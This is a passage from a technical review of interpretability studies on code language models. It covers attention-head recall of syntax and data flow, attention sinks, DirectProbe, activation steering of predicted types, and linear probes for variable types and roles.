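The parameter list `(a, b)` and the statement `return c`, both from the function `f` in the first section, illustrate these measures. The five tokens of the parameter list have the same parent in the tree, so there are ten links between them, and the link between `return` and `c` brings the total to eleven. Suppose one head links only neighbouring tokens, while another finds nine of the eleven links but adds three wrong ones.

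| | Neighbours only | Wider links |
|---|---|---|
| Links drawn | 5 | 12 |
| Correct links | 5 | 9 |
| Precision | 100% | 75% |
| Recall | 45% | 82% |
| F-score | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Edits needed | 6 | 5 |
| Edits per token | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The last two rows give the graph edit distance, which is the number of links one would have to add or delete to turn the head's graph into the program's. For the head with wider links, this takes two additions and three deletions. Anand and colleagues divide the distance by the number of tokens to compare long and short programs. Their definition is slightly more lenient than this count, because the graphs only have to match in shape, and exchanging one token for another does not add to the distance.

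### Why the threshold matters

In earlier attention studies, Wan and colleagues and others counted only weights above 0.3 and looked for the head with the best precision. Anand and colleagues found that this threshold discards more than 99.5% of the weights. The remaining weights had high precision but very low recall.

With so few links, a head can get high precision by attending only to the next token, because a token is almost always syntactically related to the next one in the same line of code. In layer 9 of CodeBERT, the head with the best precision mostly did this. The head with the best F-score also linked tokens that were further apart, which is better evidence of syntactic structure.

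The objection applies only partly to Wan and colleagues, who excluded adjacent tokens from their count. But their result for CodeBERT's best head is also a precision score, so it doesn't measure how much of the syntax tree the head covers.

The 99.5% figure is weaker evidence of missing code structure than it seems, because the weights in a row add up to one. In a program of 200 tokens, an encoder's average weight is 0.005, so nearly all weights have to be small whatever the head has learned. This constraint also explains the low recall, since at most three weights in a row can exceed 0.3. A token can therefore have at most three links, even if it is related to twenty others in the tree.

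Anand and colleagues tried thresholds between 0 and 0.4, found that most heads had their highest F-score at 0.05, and used that value in all their main comparisons. This threshold allows up to 19 links per token, which is enough for most statements but not all. A Python list of 50 numbers has 101 tokens, counting commas and brackets, and these form 5,050 pairs with the same parent. A head can produce at most 101 × 19 = 1,919 links here, so its recall on the list cannot exceed 38%, even if every link is correct.

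### How much of the program a head covers

For each layer, Anand and colleagues took the attention head with the highest F-score and reported its recall. The models typically captured 30 to 40% of the syntactic relations and about half of the data-flow relations. No model exceeded 40% for syntax or about 55% for data flow, whatever its size or training. In the deeper layers, encoder-decoders did much better on syntax than the other models, while CodeGen captured little of either kind of structure.

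Models with further training on a particular task also did not capture a higher share of the relations than comparable models without it. These were a version of CodeT5 tuned to summarize code, and CodeRL, a larger CodeT5 that its developers trained to write programs by rewarding it for passing tests.

These figures are for one head at a time, so they don't measure the share of a program's structure that a model knows. A layer has many heads, and each can capture different relations. One head could link matching brackets while another links variables to their operators. Each might have a recall of 40%, although together they covered 80% of the syntax graph. The recall of the best single head is therefore only a lower limit for the layer. A larger model could also spread the same relations over more heads, which would lower the recall of each head even if the model still captured all of those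 relations.

Anand and colleagues also asked which relations were missing. They measured each head's edit distance to the full syntax graph and to a version that kept all the tokens but only the links between syntactic tokens, such as keywords, operators and brackets. They conclude that attention captures relations among syntactic tokens and among identifiers, but largely misses those between a syntactic token and an identifier. In `if c > b`, for example, a head might link `if` with the colon at the end of the line, and `c` with an earlier `c`, but not `if` with `c`.

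Edit distance is an awkward measure for this purpose because it falls automatically when the target graph has fewer links. In the example above, a head that drew no links would be 11 edits away from the full syntax graph but only three away from the graph without identifier links, which keeps only the links among the two parentheses and the comma. A lower distance can therefore mean that the head has too few links of every kind, rather than that it specifically ignores identifiers.

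Averaging attention weights over the pieces of a name adds a further bias against identifiers. Suppose the tokenizer splits `col_offset` into three pieces, and a head gives them a total weight of 0.12. The average is 0.04, which is too low to count as a link. The same total weight on the keyword `if`, which is a single token, would count. The shortage of links between keywords and identifiers may be real, but part of it could come from this averaging. Summing the weights that the pieces receive would remove this problem.

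Decoders are at a further disadvantage if a scoring method counts attention links in both directions between related tokens. A decoder's tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the model can match at most half of these links. A fair comparison with encoders has to count each pair once, in whichever direction the model can use.

### Decoders and the first token

CodeGen's low recall may also have a cause unrelated to code. Language models often put most of their attention on an "attention sink", a token that carries little meaning and is usually the first in the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B, a general language model from Meta, went to the first token. They also found that in about 80% of the model's heads, tokens on average gave at least 30% of their attention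 to the first one.

An attention head's weights must sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to copy, and the first token is a convenient place to put the excess. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes this to the decoder's mask, which lets every later token attend to the first but prevents the first from taking in information from any other.

The weight on the first token also has little effect. A head passes on each token's weight multiplied by a vector computed from that token's hidden state, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that this vector is much smaller for the first token than for the others. It also notes that the first token attracts attention even if it is an ordinary word rather than a special start marker. In a Python function, the first token would often be `def`.

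Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they keep information from mixing too much as it passes through many layers. They changed a single word in the input to Google's Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the hidden states when they removed the start marker. Their theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models, and they confirmed this within the Llama 3.1 family.

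A sink would distort the scores. If 80% of a token's attention goes to the first token, the others share 20%, and at most three of them can exceed the threshold of 0.05, compared with 19 when there is no sink. This alone can lower recall considerably. The link to `def` is also wrong for most tokens, which lowers precision and raises the edit distance. A larger model with stronger sinks would then appear to encode less syntax, even if it distributed the rest of its attention in the same way as a smaller model.

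Some heads also work only in particular contexts. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that activates when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. A head in a code model could do the same with closing brackets, linking each one to its opening bracket and doing nothing for other tokens. Such a head would have very low recall even though it had learned a real rule of syntax.

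This explanation has limits. Anand and colleagues scored the best head in each layer, so sinks can account for a low score only if they affect nearly all the heads in that layer. The largest model in their study is also about a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and its sinks may be much weaker. One could test the explanation by ignoring the first token, rescaling the other weights to add up to one, and calculating recall again.

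Encoders have sinks too. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, found that the start and end markers in CodeBERT receive more attention on average than any type of code token. Such markers may still give an encoder an advantage in the scoring. Because they are not part of the program, attention to them reduces the weight on code tokens but adds no wrong links between those tokens.

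Saad and Sharma also tested whether attention weights are the right thing to measure. Using 5,000 functions each in Java and Python, they multiplied every weight by the length of the vector that the head would pass on. With this adjustment, the start and end markers mattered less than identifiers. For Python, they measured how often each head's strong links joined tokens with the same parent. The best head in layer 2 reached 83.4% with the adjusted weights and 54.8% with attention alone. In layer 4, the figures were 76.7% and 38.8%.

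The adjustment did not help in every layer, and in layer 3 attention alone was slightly better. The percentages are also precisions, and precision is a weak measure for heads that link only neighbouring tokens. They still show that how much syntax one finds in the same model can depend heavily on whether one looks at the attention weights or at the information the heads pass on.

One study suggests that single attention maps also miss useful information in larger decoders. In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) recorded the eye movements of 25 developers as they answered questions about code, and gave the same questions to CodeGen (16 billion parameters), InCoder (6 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). CodeGen's attention best matched where the developers looked, but the rank correlation was only 0.23. The models also differ in their training, so CodeGen's size may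 not explain its closer match.

The researchers found more information in CodeGen's attention when they combined layers. Their method links two tokens if mostly the same tokens attend to one in one layer and to the other in the next. Using these links, they predicted which line a developer would look at next with 47% accuracy, compared with 42.3% for a prediction based on other developers' sessions. This makes weak links in individual heads less convincing as evidence that a large decoder has little information about how the parts of a program relate, although where people look is not the same as program structure.

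### Clustering hidden states with DirectProbe

Anand and colleagues examined hidden states as well as attention, using DirectProbe, a method that Zhou and Srikumar (2021) introduced for models of human language. DirectProbe avoids training a classifier, whose results can depend on chance. In one of Zhou and Srikumar's tests, the same classifier's accuracy varied by as much as 8% between training runs.

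DirectProbe treats each labelled example as a point in the space of hidden states and starts with every point as its own cluster. It then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, provided that the merged cluster would not overlap with a cluster of a different label, until no more mergers are possible. It checks for overlap using each cluster's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the cluster's points.

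A linear probe could in principle fit the data perfectly if there are as many clusters as labels, because flat boundaries can then separate the labels, but no linear probe can if there are more clusters than labels. DirectProbe tests the clustering on new examples by giving each example the label of the nearest cluster.

The number of clusters needs careful interpretation because a few exceptions can apparently prevent many clusters from merging. In a test with 17 parts of speech, Zhou and Srikumar got 1,487 clusters for RoBERTa-large, although a linear classifier fitted 99.97% of the same examples. They therefore suggest that clusters of one or two points can count as noise.

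Anand and colleagues argue that earlier probing studies were wrong to assume that models encode relations linearly. The additional clusters in their results mean that flat boundaries could not perfectly separate the labels. But most of these clusters contained a single point, so their number alone does not show that a linear probe would miss much of the information.

They used 80% of the examples to build the clusters and 20% to test them, in three tasks:

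| Task | Pair of tokens | Labels | Input to DirectProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distance | Keyword and any token, or keyword and identifier | 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 edges | Difference between the two hidden states |
| Siblings | Keyword and any token, or keyword and identifier | Same part of the tree, or not | Both hidden states |
| Data flow | Two identifiers | No link, value comes from, or value computed from | Both hidden states |

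The distance between a keyword and an identifier in the syntax tree can show the identifier's role. In `if c:`, the variable is two edges from `if`, and in `if c > b:` it is three edges away because the comparison adds a level to the tree. In a function definition, the function's name is two edges from `def`, an ordinary parameter is three edges away, and a parameter with a default value is four. A model whose hidden states reflected these distances would have the information to tell the roles apart.

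Anand and colleagues conclude from their tests with identifiers that the hidden states do not contain enough information to distinguish types of identifier or subtle differences in syntax. This agrees with their finding that attention largely fails to capture links between keywords and identifiers. If this holds for code models in general, the gap is serious, because much of a program's grammar concerns where and how names can be used.

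However, the tree-distance test may underestimate the models. It uses only the difference between two hidden states, because work on human language had found that the squared distance between vectors can reflect distance in a tree. The subtraction discards whatever the two states have in common, so even if an identifier's hidden state clearly marks it as a parameter with a default value, part of that information could be lost. The sibling test avoids this problem by keeping both hidden states, but it detects only whether two tokens belong together, which reveals less about an identifier's role.

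### Size in the data-flow results

Data flow gives the clearest reason to doubt the general claim about size. Anand and colleagues tested the last-layer hidden states of their models on two types of data-flow link. CodeGen, their largest model, scored 0.86 and 0.92, where 1 would be perfect, and CodeT5, which is many times smaller, scored 0.86 and 0.90. CodeGen's hidden states thus did no worse than CodeT5's on this test, although its attention showed little data flow in the deeper layers.

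The two results are compatible. Each layer adds its output to the hidden states it receives, so information that early heads gathered can remain available even if later heads no longer attend to the tokens it came from. Low recall in a deep layer means that the heads there are not drawing these links, but the model may still represent them.

Names provide clues in this test, as they did in Ma and colleagues' test of data dependence. When a value comes from an earlier variable, the two usually have the same name, but when it is computed from another variable, the names usually differ, as with `c` and `a` in `c = a - 1`. Hidden states that preserve the names would therefore make the two types of link much easier to tell apart. The equal scores of CodeGen and CodeT5 are good evidence that larger models do not lose information, but weaker evidence that either model tracks values through a program.

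Another size comparison in the same table is unusable because the data-flow rows for CodeT5+ with 770 million and with 2 billion parameters are identical. The two models differ in size and, according to *CodeT5+*, in tokenizer, so they are unlikely to produce the same figures throughout. One row is probably a copying mistake. Anand and colleagues also repeat a row for the 2-billion-parameter decoder in another table, and in a third, the percentages for PLBART add up to 150%. These problems don't directly affect the rows for CodeGen and CodeT5, but they are a reason not to rely much on small differences.

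### Which large models the study tested

The name CodeGen is misleading too, because the model that Anand and colleagues tested must be CodeGen2. Their model has 3.7 billion parameters and can fill in missing passages. The first CodeGen models learned only by predicting the next token, and *A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence* (2024) lists their sizes as 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters. *CodeGen2* (Nijkamp, Hayashi and colleagues, 2023) presents a second series, which includes a model with 3.7 billion parameters and was also trained to fill in missing passages.

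CodeT5+ 2B combines a 350-million-parameter encoder with a 2-billion-parameter decoder taken from CodeGen. During training, Salesforce's researchers updated the encoder and a new layer connecting it to the decoder, but kept most of the decoder frozen. The encoder's scores are therefore not evidence of what happens at 2 billion parameters. Scores for the decoder reflect an original CodeGen model more than one trained with its encoder from the start.

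The study's conclusion about models above a billion parameters therefore rests on CodeGen2 and a mostly frozen CodeGen decoder. Neither was particularly good at writing code. Nijkamp and colleagues report that CodeGen2 with 3.7 billion parameters solved 14.88% of the HumanEval exercises on the first attempt. CodeT5+ with 770 million parameters solved 15.5% after some additional training on Python, and the 2-billion-parameter version solved 24.2%. The attention study did not include StarCoder, which is a stronger model.

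Nijkamp and colleagues offer some independent support for the view that size alone does not produce better representations. They trained models with 1 billion parameters that could use both earlier and later tokens for part of the input, then fine-tuned them to detect defective code. These models performed worse than CodeBERT, which has an eighth as many parameters. The test measured how useful the hidden states were for one task after further training, and the models were much smaller than StarCoder. The result makes the advantage of small encoders more credible for classifying code, but it does not show that larger decoders contain less information about a program's syntax or data flow.

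## Evidence that large decoders represent types and what variables do

Despite low scores from probes and attention maps, large decoders may hold semantic knowledge in a form that those methods miss. Several studies from 2024 to 2026 looked for narrower kinds of knowledge, such as a variable's type or its role in a loop, and found both in decoders with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Two of the research groups also changed the models' hidden states while the models ran. This often corrected a mispredicted type, but it rarely changed a variable's role without breaking the program.

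None of these studies ran a small encoder such as CodeBERT on the same test, and none measured syntax for comparison. They therefore show that large decoders have some semantic knowledge, but not that the gap between syntax and semantics has narrowed.

### Correcting mispredicted types

Python and TypeScript let programmers declare types for some variables and not others. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, tested whether models can fill in a missing type declaration. The right type often depends on what the program does with the variable later. In the function `f` from the first section, the evidence that `a` is a number comes from the subtraction in statement 1, not from the first line.

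A decoder that reads `f` from left to right would have to predict the type of `a` before it reaches the subtraction. A fill-in-the-middle prompt avoids this by giving the text before the gap, `def f(a:`, then the rest of the function, then a marker after which the model writes the missing piece. The hidden state at that marker can draw on the whole program, which removes much of the decoder's disadvantage against an encoder. Developers of code models commonly rearrange about half of the training texts into this order.

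Lucchetti and Guha tested five decoders from 2023 and 2024: StarCoderBase with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Code Llama Instruct 7B, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, and the general-purpose model Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B. The two "Instruct" models, which are trained to follow requests, received the task as a chat message.

For each model, the researchers collected real programs in which it predicted a type correctly. They edited each program at random until the prediction failed. An edit could rename a function's parameter, delete another type declaration, rename a type the programmer had defined, or introduce a new name for a built-in type. None of these edits changes what the program does. In one Python file, a model correctly predicted `dict` for a parameter named `config`. When the researchers renamed the parameter to `__tmp0`, the model predicted `Repository`, a made-up type.

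Such a failure has two possible explanations. The model may have been guessing from names all along, or it may be able to work out types but fail to do so when a program looks unusual. To find out which, Lucchetti and Guha computed a steering vector for each layer ℓ:

v_ℓ = (1 / |D|) Σ [A_ℓ(p⁺) − A_ℓ(p⁻)]

Here p⁺ is an original prompt, p⁻ is its edited version, and D is the set of such pairs. A_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ of the last token before the prediction. The vector is the average difference between the hidden states that led to a correct type and those that led to a wrong one. The researchers then gave the model other edited programs and added the vectors to the last token's hidden states at five consecutive layers.

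The models had mispredicted every program in the test, so their accuracy without steering was zero. On TypeScript programs with all kinds of edits, steering corrected 50 to 60% of the errors, depending on the model. When the edits only renamed types, it corrected up to 80%. Steering worked best in the later middle layers.

A steering vector is the same for every program, so it can't contain the right type for each one. No type was correct for more than four of the 100 programs in a test set, so a vector that merely favoured one type would correct at most 4% of them. The model itself must have produced the specific type once the vector had shifted its hidden states. Steering almost always helped more than two worked examples in the prompt.

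Vectors computed from TypeScript corrected errors in Python nearly as well as vectors computed from Python, and the reverse was true. The models therefore seem to handle types similarly in both languages.

### What steering leaves unexplained

An earlier version of the paper gives exact figures for StarCoderBase, a 2023 model. In it, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) compared their vectors with random ones. The table shows the share of errors corrected, with the result for a random vector after the slash:

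| Edits | 1B, Python | 1B, TypeScript | 7B, Python | 7B, TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90% / 10% | 75% / 11% | 84% / 7% | 69% / 7% |
| Remove type declarations | 48% / 20% | 41% / 31% | 49% / 11% | 39% / 18% |
| Rename variables | 24% / 17% | 29% / 26% | 20% / 11% | 26% / 9% |
| All edits | 36% / 16% | 51% / 11% | 50% / 10% | 40% / 4% |

Steering worked clearly better than a random vector when the edits renamed types. It was much less effective when they renamed variables, and for the 1-billion-parameter model on TypeScript it was barely better than the random vector. This weakens the claim that the models infer types from a program's semantics. If they did, a parameter's name should matter little. When only types are renamed, a model can still guess from a parameter named `config` that it holds a dictionary.

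Part of the weak result may come from the scoring, which accepts only the type that the programmer wrote. A model gets no credit for predicting `any`, which TypeScript allows everywhere, or `dict` instead of the more specific `Config`, even if the program still passes the type checker. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edit in the 2025 version, Lucchetti and Guha found that steering corrected fewer errors when more of the original mispredictions passed the type checker (correlation −0.69). Steering was good at replacing wrong types but not at making vague types more precise.

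Memorization is another possible explanation. Most of the models had seen the original files in training, so steering could work partly by making an edited file look more ordinary to the model, which then recalls the declaration. Transfer between languages does not rule this out, because a vector with that effect might work in both. Testing on programs written after the models were trained would help separate memorization from inference.

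The larger StarCoderBase model was no easier to correct than the smaller one. But each model had its own test set, made from programs it had mispredicted, so we can't tell from the percentages which model encodes more about types.

The 2024 version also compared steering with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Within one pass through the data, fine-tuning the smaller model on Python programs with renamed types brought it to about the same accuracy as steering. Lucchetti and Guha take this as a sign that steering reaches the part of the model responsible for the task. The model also needed little training to handle the edits, which fits the view that it already had most of the necessary knowledge.

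### Attention heads that carry types

Steering shows that a model can produce the right type, but not how type information travels through the model. *Beyond Syntax* (North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, 2025) looked for attention heads that carry this information in three general language models: GPT-J 6B (2021), Llama 2 7B (2023) and Pythia 2.8B (2023).

They generated short programs in Python, Java and Go and searched for attention heads in which a variable's name attended most to the word for its type. A head had to do this in every example in all three languages. Each model had such heads, even though the languages declare types differently. Java puts the type before the name, as in `int x`, whereas Python and Go put it after. A decoder attends only to earlier tokens, so in Python and Go its heads can link a name to its type only when the name occurs again.

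These heads connect a type with an identifier, which is close to the kind of link that Anand and colleagues found missing from attention. The findings are compatible because such a specialized head would have very low recall in Anand and colleagues' scoring.

North and colleagues then trained probes, which were small neural networks with one hidden layer, to predict a variable's type. Probes on the output of the heads were always right. Probes on the hidden states after those heads were also perfect on the language they were trained on, and most did well on the other two. With Llama 2, these probes were at least 95% accurate on languages they weren't trained on. The lowest accuracy was 72%, for a Pythia probe trained on Go and tested on Java.

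Next, the researchers set the output of all the selected heads to zero and ran the same probes again. This kind of intervention is known as ablation. The table shows the accuracy of each probe on its own language, before and after:

| Model | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.00 → 0.55 | 1.00 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 1.00 → 0.30 | 1.00 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 0.85 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.00 → 0.44 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 0.91 |

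The drop for Python suggests that the heads supply much of the type information for that language. For Java, other parts of the model must supply enough of it for the probes to work. North and colleagues suggest that the Java and Go probes can use features specific to each language's syntax instead. Llama 2's accuracy on Go fell to 0.40, which does not fit this explanation. North and colleagues also suggest that models may translate other languages into something like Python internally, but they have not tested this.

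The researchers did not compare the ablation with zeroing other heads. Zeroing any group of heads changes the hidden states, and a probe trained on normal hidden states may fail for that reason alone. The researchers also did not test whether the models wrote worse code after the ablation, so the experiment shows where the probes' information comes from but not whether the models use it.

The task is also easy, because the generated programs state each variable's type and the heads only have to find the right word and copy information from it. Finding that word in three notations takes more than a fixed rule about position, but the model does not have to infer a type from how the program uses a variable.

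*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) supports the idea that models share knowledge between programming languages. It reports that code models have some neurons specialized for one language and others that matter for all languages, and that the middle layers represent concepts independently of the language. Lucchetti and Guha's steering also worked best around the middle layers.

### Types that the program does not state

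In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) came closer to testing type inference because some of their programs contain no type declarations. They probed two code models from 2023, SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) and Code Llama (7 billion). They generated 90,000 programs in three versions: Java, Python with declared types, and Python without them. They randomized the names and values so that a probe could not learn to associate a particular name with a type.

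Each program defines two functions and then calls one of them, but part of the function's name is missing. In the following example, written in the same style, only one choice fits:

```python
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1

def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)

n = 305
y = f_?(n)
```

The answer is `f_a`, because `len` does not accept an integer. The input to a linear probe was the hidden state at the point where the model would fill the gap, and its target was the type of the argument `n`, the type of the result `y`, or the function itself. The eight possible types were four basic types and a list of each.

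The scores below are for Python without declared types. Each score is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the same probe trained on random labels, in percentage points. A perfect probe would score about 87.5 on the two type tests and 50 on the choice of function.

| Prediction | SantaCoder 1.1B | Code Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of the argument | 85 | 84 |
| Type of the result | 40 | 44 |
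| Which function fits | 4 | 12 |

Both models represented the argument's type almost perfectly. Here, too, the program contains a strong clue, since a value such as `305` or `"abc"` shows its type. The model only has to carry that information from the assignment to the call.

The result's type is harder to work out because it depends on which function fits the argument and what that function returns. A score of 40 to 44 corresponds to slightly more than 50% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight types. But a model could reach about 50% by representing what both functions return without representing which one applies. The low scores on the choice of function make this explanation plausible.

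In Java, by contrast, both models scored more than 80 on the result's type and nearly 50 on the choice of function. The Java programs declare the types of the functions' parameters and of the result. The models thus matched declared types well, but there is much less evidence that they worked out a function's type from its body.

Gorgone and Carcassi also trained probes on one language and tested them on the other. A probe trained on Python without type declarations scored 73 on Java argument types with SantaCoder and 47 with Code Llama. This supports the finding that models represent types similarly in different languages, and shows that such a probe can be learned without declared types.

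Giving variables names that contained a wrong type lowered the argument score for untyped Python from 85 to 76 with SantaCoder and from 84 to 61 with Code Llama. Both models still scored far above chance. Code Llama has about six times as many parameters as SantaCoder, but it was more sensitive to the names and had no general advantage.

Gorgone and Carcassi at first mistakenly split Code Llama's gap marker into four tokens, and the scores improved when they gave it to the model as a single special token. They did not steer the models or ablate anything, so their study does not test whether the models use the types.

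### Eleven roles for variables

A type shows what kind of value a variable holds, but not what the variable is for. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, tested whether models represent a variable's purpose. They used a list of eleven roles that the computer scientist Jorma Sajaniemi had developed to describe how programmers use variables. This short program contains several:

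```python
total = 0
best = scores[0]
for s in scores:
    total = total + s
    if s > best:
        best = s
```

The variable `best` is a most-wanted holder because it keeps the best value found so far. `total` is a gatherer, which accumulates values, and `s` is a walker, which moves through a data structure. Other roles include the stepper, which takes a predictable series of values, and the one-way flag, which has two possible values and changes at most once.

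Roles do not follow directly from the syntax tree. The statements `total = total + s` and `i = i + 1` have the same form, but the first usually belongs to a gatherer, which adds new data each time, and the second to a stepper, which adds a fixed amount. A most-wanted holder needs a starting value, a comparison inside a loop and a replacement that happens only if the comparison succeeds. The function `f` compares `c` with `b` and may replace `c`, but `c` is not a most-wanted holder because `f` has no loop.

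Vasson and colleagues labelled variables by role in 126,926 files of real code, nearly all in C, C++, JavaScript and Python, with a few in Ruby. They wrote a rule for each role and applied the rules automatically with Joern, which Ma and colleagues had used to build program graphs. About 1.7 million variables received at least one role.

The automatic labels are imperfect. An annotator checked 660 variables without seeing them. Across all roles, 86% of the automatic labels matched the annotator's, and the rules found 68% of the roles the annotator saw. The rules found all 19 most-wanted holders in the sample, but fewer than half of the most-recent holders, which store the latest value. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so these figures do not apply to the whole collection.

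### Probes on matched variables

The researchers probed five decoders: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. All are general language models newer than StarCoder. The researchers paired each variable that had a given role with one that didn't, in the same language and with the same kind of declaration. They also tried to match features such as code length, number of loops and name length. This makes it harder for a probe to succeed by relying on, for instance, the tendency of most-wanted holders to appear in code with loops.

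The probes were linear, and the test set contained 4,238 pairs. The main metric was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen variable with the role higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The five models scored between 0.906 and 0.913, averaged over all roles and four layers per model.

Model size made almost no difference, even though the largest model has about six times as many parameters as the smallest. But the models come from three families and differ in their training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

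Two baseline classifiers used only text, and were tested on a smaller set of 100 pairs per role. One received the characters of the variable's name and reached an AUROC of 0.602. The other received the code up to the point where the probe read the model and reached 0.740. When the researchers replaced the variable names with neutral ones, the name baseline fell to 0.492, about chance, while the probes still reached 0.878 to 0.887, a loss of at most 0.017. The models' hidden states therefore contain much more information about a variable's role than its name does.

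The probes' advantage over plain text varied by role. For most-wanted holders, the probes reached an average precision (another ranking score) of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the code baseline and 0.50 for chance. Code that keeps a maximum often contains words such as `max` or a characteristic comparison, so a classifier can recognise much of it without analysing the program.

The results also varied by language. For steppers, the AUROC was 0.972 in Python but only 0.682 in JavaScript, so a high average can include cases in which the probes recover little.

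### Edits that change a role

A harder test is to change a variable's role while leaving most of the program unchanged. In the example above, replacing `total = total + s` with `total = s` turns `total` from a gatherer into a most-recent holder without changing the names or the loop.

Vasson and colleagues used 1,698 such pairs, after language models had checked that each edit removed the original role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81.3 to 87.7% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 75.0% for the code baseline. The probes' advantage is fairly small, between 6 and 13 percentage points, because the edits also leave traces in the text.

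The probes did much worse at yes-or-no classification, still assigning the original role to 68 to 71% of the edited variables. They had learned their cut-off from ordinary pairs, and most of the edits lowered the score without pushing it below that cut-off. For example, if the cut-off is 0.5 and an edit reduces a variable's score from 0.9 to 0.7, the probe ranks the pair correctly but still misclassifies the edited version.

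This suggests that much of the probes' success comes from the code that usually surrounds a role. A loop that once computed a total still contains a variable named `total`, a starting value of zero and perhaps a comment about the sum. The ranking improved on the text baseline, so the hidden states also reflect the update that defines the role, but that signal is often too weak to outweigh the surrounding cues. The AUROC of about 0.91 therefore overstates how well these models distinguish what a variable does from what such code typically looks like.

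### The position of the readout

The probe's results depended very heavily on the position it read in the decoder. In `best = s`, a decoder's hidden state for `best` can't reflect the assigned value because the decoder hasn't read `s` yet. Vasson and colleagues therefore inserted another use of the variable, such as `print(best)`, directly after the relevant statement or loop header and read the hidden state there.

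They compared this with two other positions, training a separate probe for each and using one layer per model. The percentages show how often the probes ranked the original above the edited version:

| Position of the readout | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| The variable's own token in the statement | 49.5 to 59.4% |
| The end of the statement | 79.0 to 91.5% |
| An inserted use of the variable after it | 85.6 to 92.0% |

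In these models, information about the edits was barely detectable at the variable's own token but was available a few tokens later, and reading it there mostly didn't require inserting anything into the program. A test that reads an encoder and a decoder at the same token can therefore greatly underestimate what the decoder represents.

### Steering the role of a variable

Vasson and colleagues also tried to change the roles of variables in code that the models wrote. They used directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature in Gemma 3 4B, for example, is active on code that tracks a minimum and on prose about the lowest fares.

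Information about a variable's role is spread across multiple features. The best single features reached an AUROC of 0.722 to 0.782, while probes that combined 64 features reached 0.853 to 0.878. Steering with one feature therefore uses only part of what a model represents about a role.

The models wrote solutions to short Python exercises from the Mostly Basic Programming Problems collection. In one experiment, the researchers added a feature's vector to the hidden state of every token the model generated, to try to introduce a role that the reference solution contained but the model's own solution lacked. With five representative features in Gemma 2 2B, this worked in at most 19% of eligible cases.

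For an exercise about finding the most frequent item, Gemma 3 4B had written only `return 0`. When steered toward the most-wanted holder role, it wrote a working search that passed all three tests. Steering produced such repairs in only eight of 292 cases across the two smaller models, and in some of them the new program did not contain the role that the researchers had targeted. All six cases that the researchers drew at random failed the tests.

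In another experiment, they removed a feature's direction from the model's weights to see whether the role would disappear. It often did, but the programs usually stopped working:

| Model | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and program passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 of 91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 of 109 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 of 187 |

Much of this is probably general damage. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the feature selected for the most-wanted holder eliminated the role in every eligible case, but removing a random feature could do the same. Removing gatherer features in Gemma 3 4B left only 4 of 30 pairs of original and changed programs free of syntax errors. Selected features produced successful changes, in which the program also passed the tests, at most 3.7 percentage points more often than random features did. None of these differences was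 statistically clear, whether features were added or removed.

The researchers then limited themselves to steering strengths that lowered correctness by at most five percentage points. They tested this on eleven combinations of model and role, using directions from both probes and sparse autoencoders. In ten of them, the best choice was no steering.

Steering may have worked better for types because the task was easier. Lucchetti and Guha restored a single type that the model had already predicted for the original program. To change a variable's role, a model has to write several statements that work together and still solve the exercise. The failure of role steering therefore does not show that the models ignore roles when they write code, but there is also little evidence that they use the directions the probes and autoencoders found.

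## What models can say about code when they are asked

Prompting is a more direct way to test what a model knows about a program. Researchers give the model some code and an instruction, such as to list every pair of dependent statements, and compare its answer with the output of a program analysis tool. Prompting needs no access to the model's weights, so it also works for closed models such as GPT-5.

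Prompting studies have mostly concluded that large models are strong on syntax, weaker on static semantics and weakest at predicting what happens when a program runs. *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025), for example, found models generally poor at static analysis but strong at coding. Probing studies give a similar ranking, but their scores can't be compared directly with those from prompting. Encoders such as CodeBERT don't generate text, so prompting studies can't compare them with large decoders.

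A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, while a prompted model gets only an instruction and perhaps a few examples. The prompted model must also write out its whole answer, often in a formal notation such as JSON, and can score zero because of a formatting mistake. However, a probe can use only the hidden states computed as the model processed the code, while a prompted model can write down intermediate steps and work out a relation that those states did not contain.

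### How to score a generated tree or graph

The main evidence for the ranking comes from *Exploring Code Analysis* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which tested a range of models on nine tasks. Wei Ma, who led the study, also led the probing work on StarCoder and Code Llama. The 2026 revision covers 21 models, from Code Llama 13B (2023) to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both 2025), and uses 3,124 samples in C, Java, Python and Solidity, a language for blockchain programs.

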